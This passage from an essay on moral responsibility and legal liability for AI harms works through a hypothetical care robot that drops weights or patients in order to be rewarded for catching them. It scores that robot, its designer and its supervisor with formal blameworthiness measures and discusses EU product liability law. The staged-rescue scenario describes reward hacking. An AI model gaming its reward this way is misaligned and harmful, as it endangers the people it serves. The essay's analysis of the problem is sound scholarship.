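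Whether there is a gap also depends on the standard we use. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts models of responsibility based on intention with models based on negligence. Intention-based models require a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. Negligence-based models require only that the person caused the damage and could have foreseen it. A developer who never imagined that her robot would stage a rescue can't be responsible under an intention-based model, but she may well be under a negligence-based one.

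People may also fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when he takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

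*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign a share to an AI system and when they can't, to study how blame shifts between people and machines. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine but expected the developers to pay more. Such studies measure whom people blame, and people may blame the wrong party.

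### Does it matter that the machine made the danger?

When a machine creates the danger itself, the responsibility gap should in most cases be narrower, since the patient would have been in no danger if nobody had put the robot on the ward. The designer of a care robot may not think of a robot that causes falls in order to prevent them. But if it drops patients because she rewarded it for catching them, the behaviour follows from the reward she chose. She could hardly call it unforeseeable, because students have long learned about rewards like this from Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so that it can clean it up again. The gap remains mainly when the reward was sensible and the behaviour has some other cause that nobody understood.

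*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. By this definition, a staged rescue that fails never leaves a responsibility gap, because the robot could have left the weight on the shelf. But the definition ignores what the agent knew, so a designer who could have prevented the death only by never building the robot would also be responsible.

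*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out that the same kind of definition often leaves nobody responsible when a group makes the decision. Suppose either of two managers could approve the reward for catches, and both did. Neither manager alone could have prevented the death, because the other's approval was enough.

### How much blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness as a matter of degree. If an agent does *a* when it could have done *a*′, its degree of blameworthiness for a harm is

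max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *a*′)),

taking whichever alternative gives the highest figure. They reduce the score if the better alternative would have been costly, so that we don't blame a man much for refusing to die in someone else's place. We can ignore this here, since it costs the robot nothing to leave a weight on a shelf.

The robot fails to catch one weight in 100 when it tries, and in one drop out of 20 it decides after letting go not to try. The man would be in no danger if the robot didn't drop the weight.

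| Conduct | Alternative | Score if the robot is sure that it will try | Score if it allows for a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the weight | Leaving it on the shelf | 0.01 | About 0.06 |
| Standing still at T2 | Trying to catch it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dropping it and then standing still | Leaving it on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

The scores for the drop depend on whose probabilities we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the agent's own beliefs but don't think we should always accept them. A drunk driver may believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. In such cases they would use the probabilities the person should have had. A robot whose own log shows one change of mind in every 20 drops should therefore score 0.06, even if it is certain that it won't change its mind. This avoids one fault of the last act view, which favours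 agents that have never doubted themselves.

The first two rows give scores for single acts, and the third gives the score for the whole policy. If the robot was sure that it would try, the scores for the single acts add up to 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, the same as the policy. If it allowed for a change of mind, they add up to about 1.05, because the score for the drop already includes the chance that the robot would make the choice it then makes at T2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework can treat a whole strategy as one action. That is the right way to judge a robot that meant to let the weight land from the start. But a robot that sincerely planned to catch it never chose the policy in the third row. It took a modest risk and later did something terrible, and the two-time analysis of contrived defences would also separate the two acts.

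The praise the robot deserves also depends on whether we judge the attempted catch alone or the whole plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise by comparing an act with a default, typically doing nothing. Trying to catch the weight at T2 raises the man's chance of survival from 0 to 0.99, so the attempt scores 0.99. The plan to drop the weight and then catch it scores 0, because the man would have been safer if the robot had done nothing.

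We can score the designer in the same way. Suppose that rewarding the robot for catches leads it to drop 50 weights in a year, while rewarding it for keeping the man safe would lead it to drop none. By choosing the reward for catches, she raises the chance of at least one injury that year by about 0.95. Even if she should have expected only a one in ten chance that the robot would learn this trick, her score is about 0.095, which is higher than the robot's score for any single drop. So even if a robot can't deserve blame, its designer may still deserve a lot of it.

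In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) consider agents who make several choices in a row. In one of their cases, someone puts off rescuing a stranger, gets another chance and takes it. Heitzig and Hiller point out that the delay still risked a death, although some accounts would assign no responsibility because the stranger lived. They propose four measures of responsibility, each of which adds up how much each choice worsened the prospects, assuming the agent does its best from then on.

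With our figures, all four measures give the same results. A robot that drops the weight scores 0.01 whether it catches the weight or its arm jams, so luck makes no difference. A robot that stands still scores 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. Its history of changing its mind doesn't affect its score, because the measures depend on the best it could still do. Heitzig and Hiller compare these measures with a stricter one, under which an agent is responsible only if its own choice made the harm certain. By that measure, the robot whose arm jammed would not be responsible at all, since the man still had a chance after each of its choices.

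Heitzig and Hiller also ask whether two choices in a row should count as one. A former lifeguard who walks past someone having a heart attack, reconsiders and then walks on has arguably failed twice. Two of their measures count both failures, so the total can exceed 1. Suppose the robot's arm is untested, so nobody can put a probability on the catch. On these measures, the robot scores 1 for dropping the weight, because the drop might have doomed the man, and another 1 if it then stands still, because a catch might have saved him. If it does catch the weight, it still scores 1 for the drop.

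Beckers holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if the outcome happened and the agent's act caused it. On his account, a robot that catches the weight isn't responsible for a death, though it may still be blameworthy for the drop. If the man dies, the robot is responsible if it believed that another act would have made his death less likely, or would have left his death equally likely but been less likely to cause it.

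That last condition is useful when several machines act together. Suppose two robots each drop a weight over the man, and each is certain that the other's weight will kill him anyway. Neither thinks it is raising the probability of his death, so both score 0 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible, and holds both robots responsible because each could have avoided being a cause. His own measure of the degree of responsibility is the increase in the probability of the harm plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is the importance given to causing the harm. If a single robot allows for a change of mind and its weight kills the man, dropping the weight scores about 0.06 + 0.06α.

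More recent work divides responsibility between agents. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) score whole strategies using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among group members according to what each contributes. They add the agents' actual strategies one at a time, assume that everyone not yet added does their best to prevent the harm, and average the results over every possible order of adding them.

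Suppose the robot drops the weight and stands still, while a supervisor fails to switch on a force beam that works nine times out of ten. If we add the robot first, the chance of death rises from 0 to 0.1, because the supervisor would use the beam. If we add it second, the chance rises from 0 to 1, because until then the robot would have left the weight on the shelf. The robot's share is the average of these two increases, 0.55, and the supervisor's share is 0.45. The supervisor's share seems far too large for someone who only failed to stop a danger that the robot created. Mu and Najib don't claim to define moral responsibility, and this result suggests that they are right not to.

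A machine could use these scores before acting, whether or not it can fairly be blamed. For example, a robot that refused any unnecessary act with a score above 0.001 would leave the weight on the shelf. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) studies how an agent can anticipate the responsibility it might bear for causing an outcome or allowing it.

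### Who pays

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. But a robot has no money of its own, so its makers or owners would have had to fund or insure it. The Commission never proposed such a law.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer must pay even if it took every care.

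A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether it can keep learning after release and the specific needs of its intended users. A robot that lets go of frail patients would almost certainly be defective, even if it nearly always caught them. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This answers Matthias's argument as far as compensation is concerned, but it does not settle who is to blame.

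In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to use for a robot whose reward led it to stage rescues, since Ng, Harada and Russell described the underlying problem in 1999. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. The proof of a staged rescue is probably in the training records and logs, which a patient will never have seen. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose this evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

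The directive doesn't cover a hospital that merely uses the robot, so a patient who sues the hospital usually has to show that it was careless. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier when AI was involved, so they are still governed by national law. A hospital might be negligent if it ignored weekly near falls or used the robot on patients the manufacturer had said not to lift with it. A developer might be negligent if she rewarded the robot for catches without testing whether it also caused the drops. If the hospital and the manufacturer are both at fault, the manufacturer can't pay the patient less for that reason, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

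### If the robot makes the catch

If the robot catches the patient unhurt, usually nobody has to pay her, because both the directive and negligence law require actual damage. The damage can be psychological, so a patient who developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder after repeated drops could still have a claim. If the robot's arms crack her rib as they stop her fall, the manufacturer owes her for the rib. It can't deduct anything for the broken hip that the catch prevented, because she would have had neither injury if the robot had kept hold of her.

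If a robot drops a patient and a nurse cracks the patient's rib while catching him, the robot's manufacturer might still have to pay for the injury. It might also have to pay if the nurse strains her back, since people can be expected to rush to help a falling patient.

A catch is unlikely to help a developer in a criminal court either. The American and German rules on abandoning an attempted crime require the offender to act voluntarily, and a catch that the robot makes by itself is no evidence that the developer changed her mind. If she had deliberately built in both the drop and the catch, she would be in the same position as anyone else who plans a rescue from the start.

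Successful catches can strengthen a later claim against the hospital or manufacturer. A hospital with a hundred near falls in its records can't plausibly say it had no warning of a later fall. A manufacturer that produces a log of 300 clean catches in its defence has good evidence that the robot's arms are reliable, but it also admits that the robot dropped patients 300 times.
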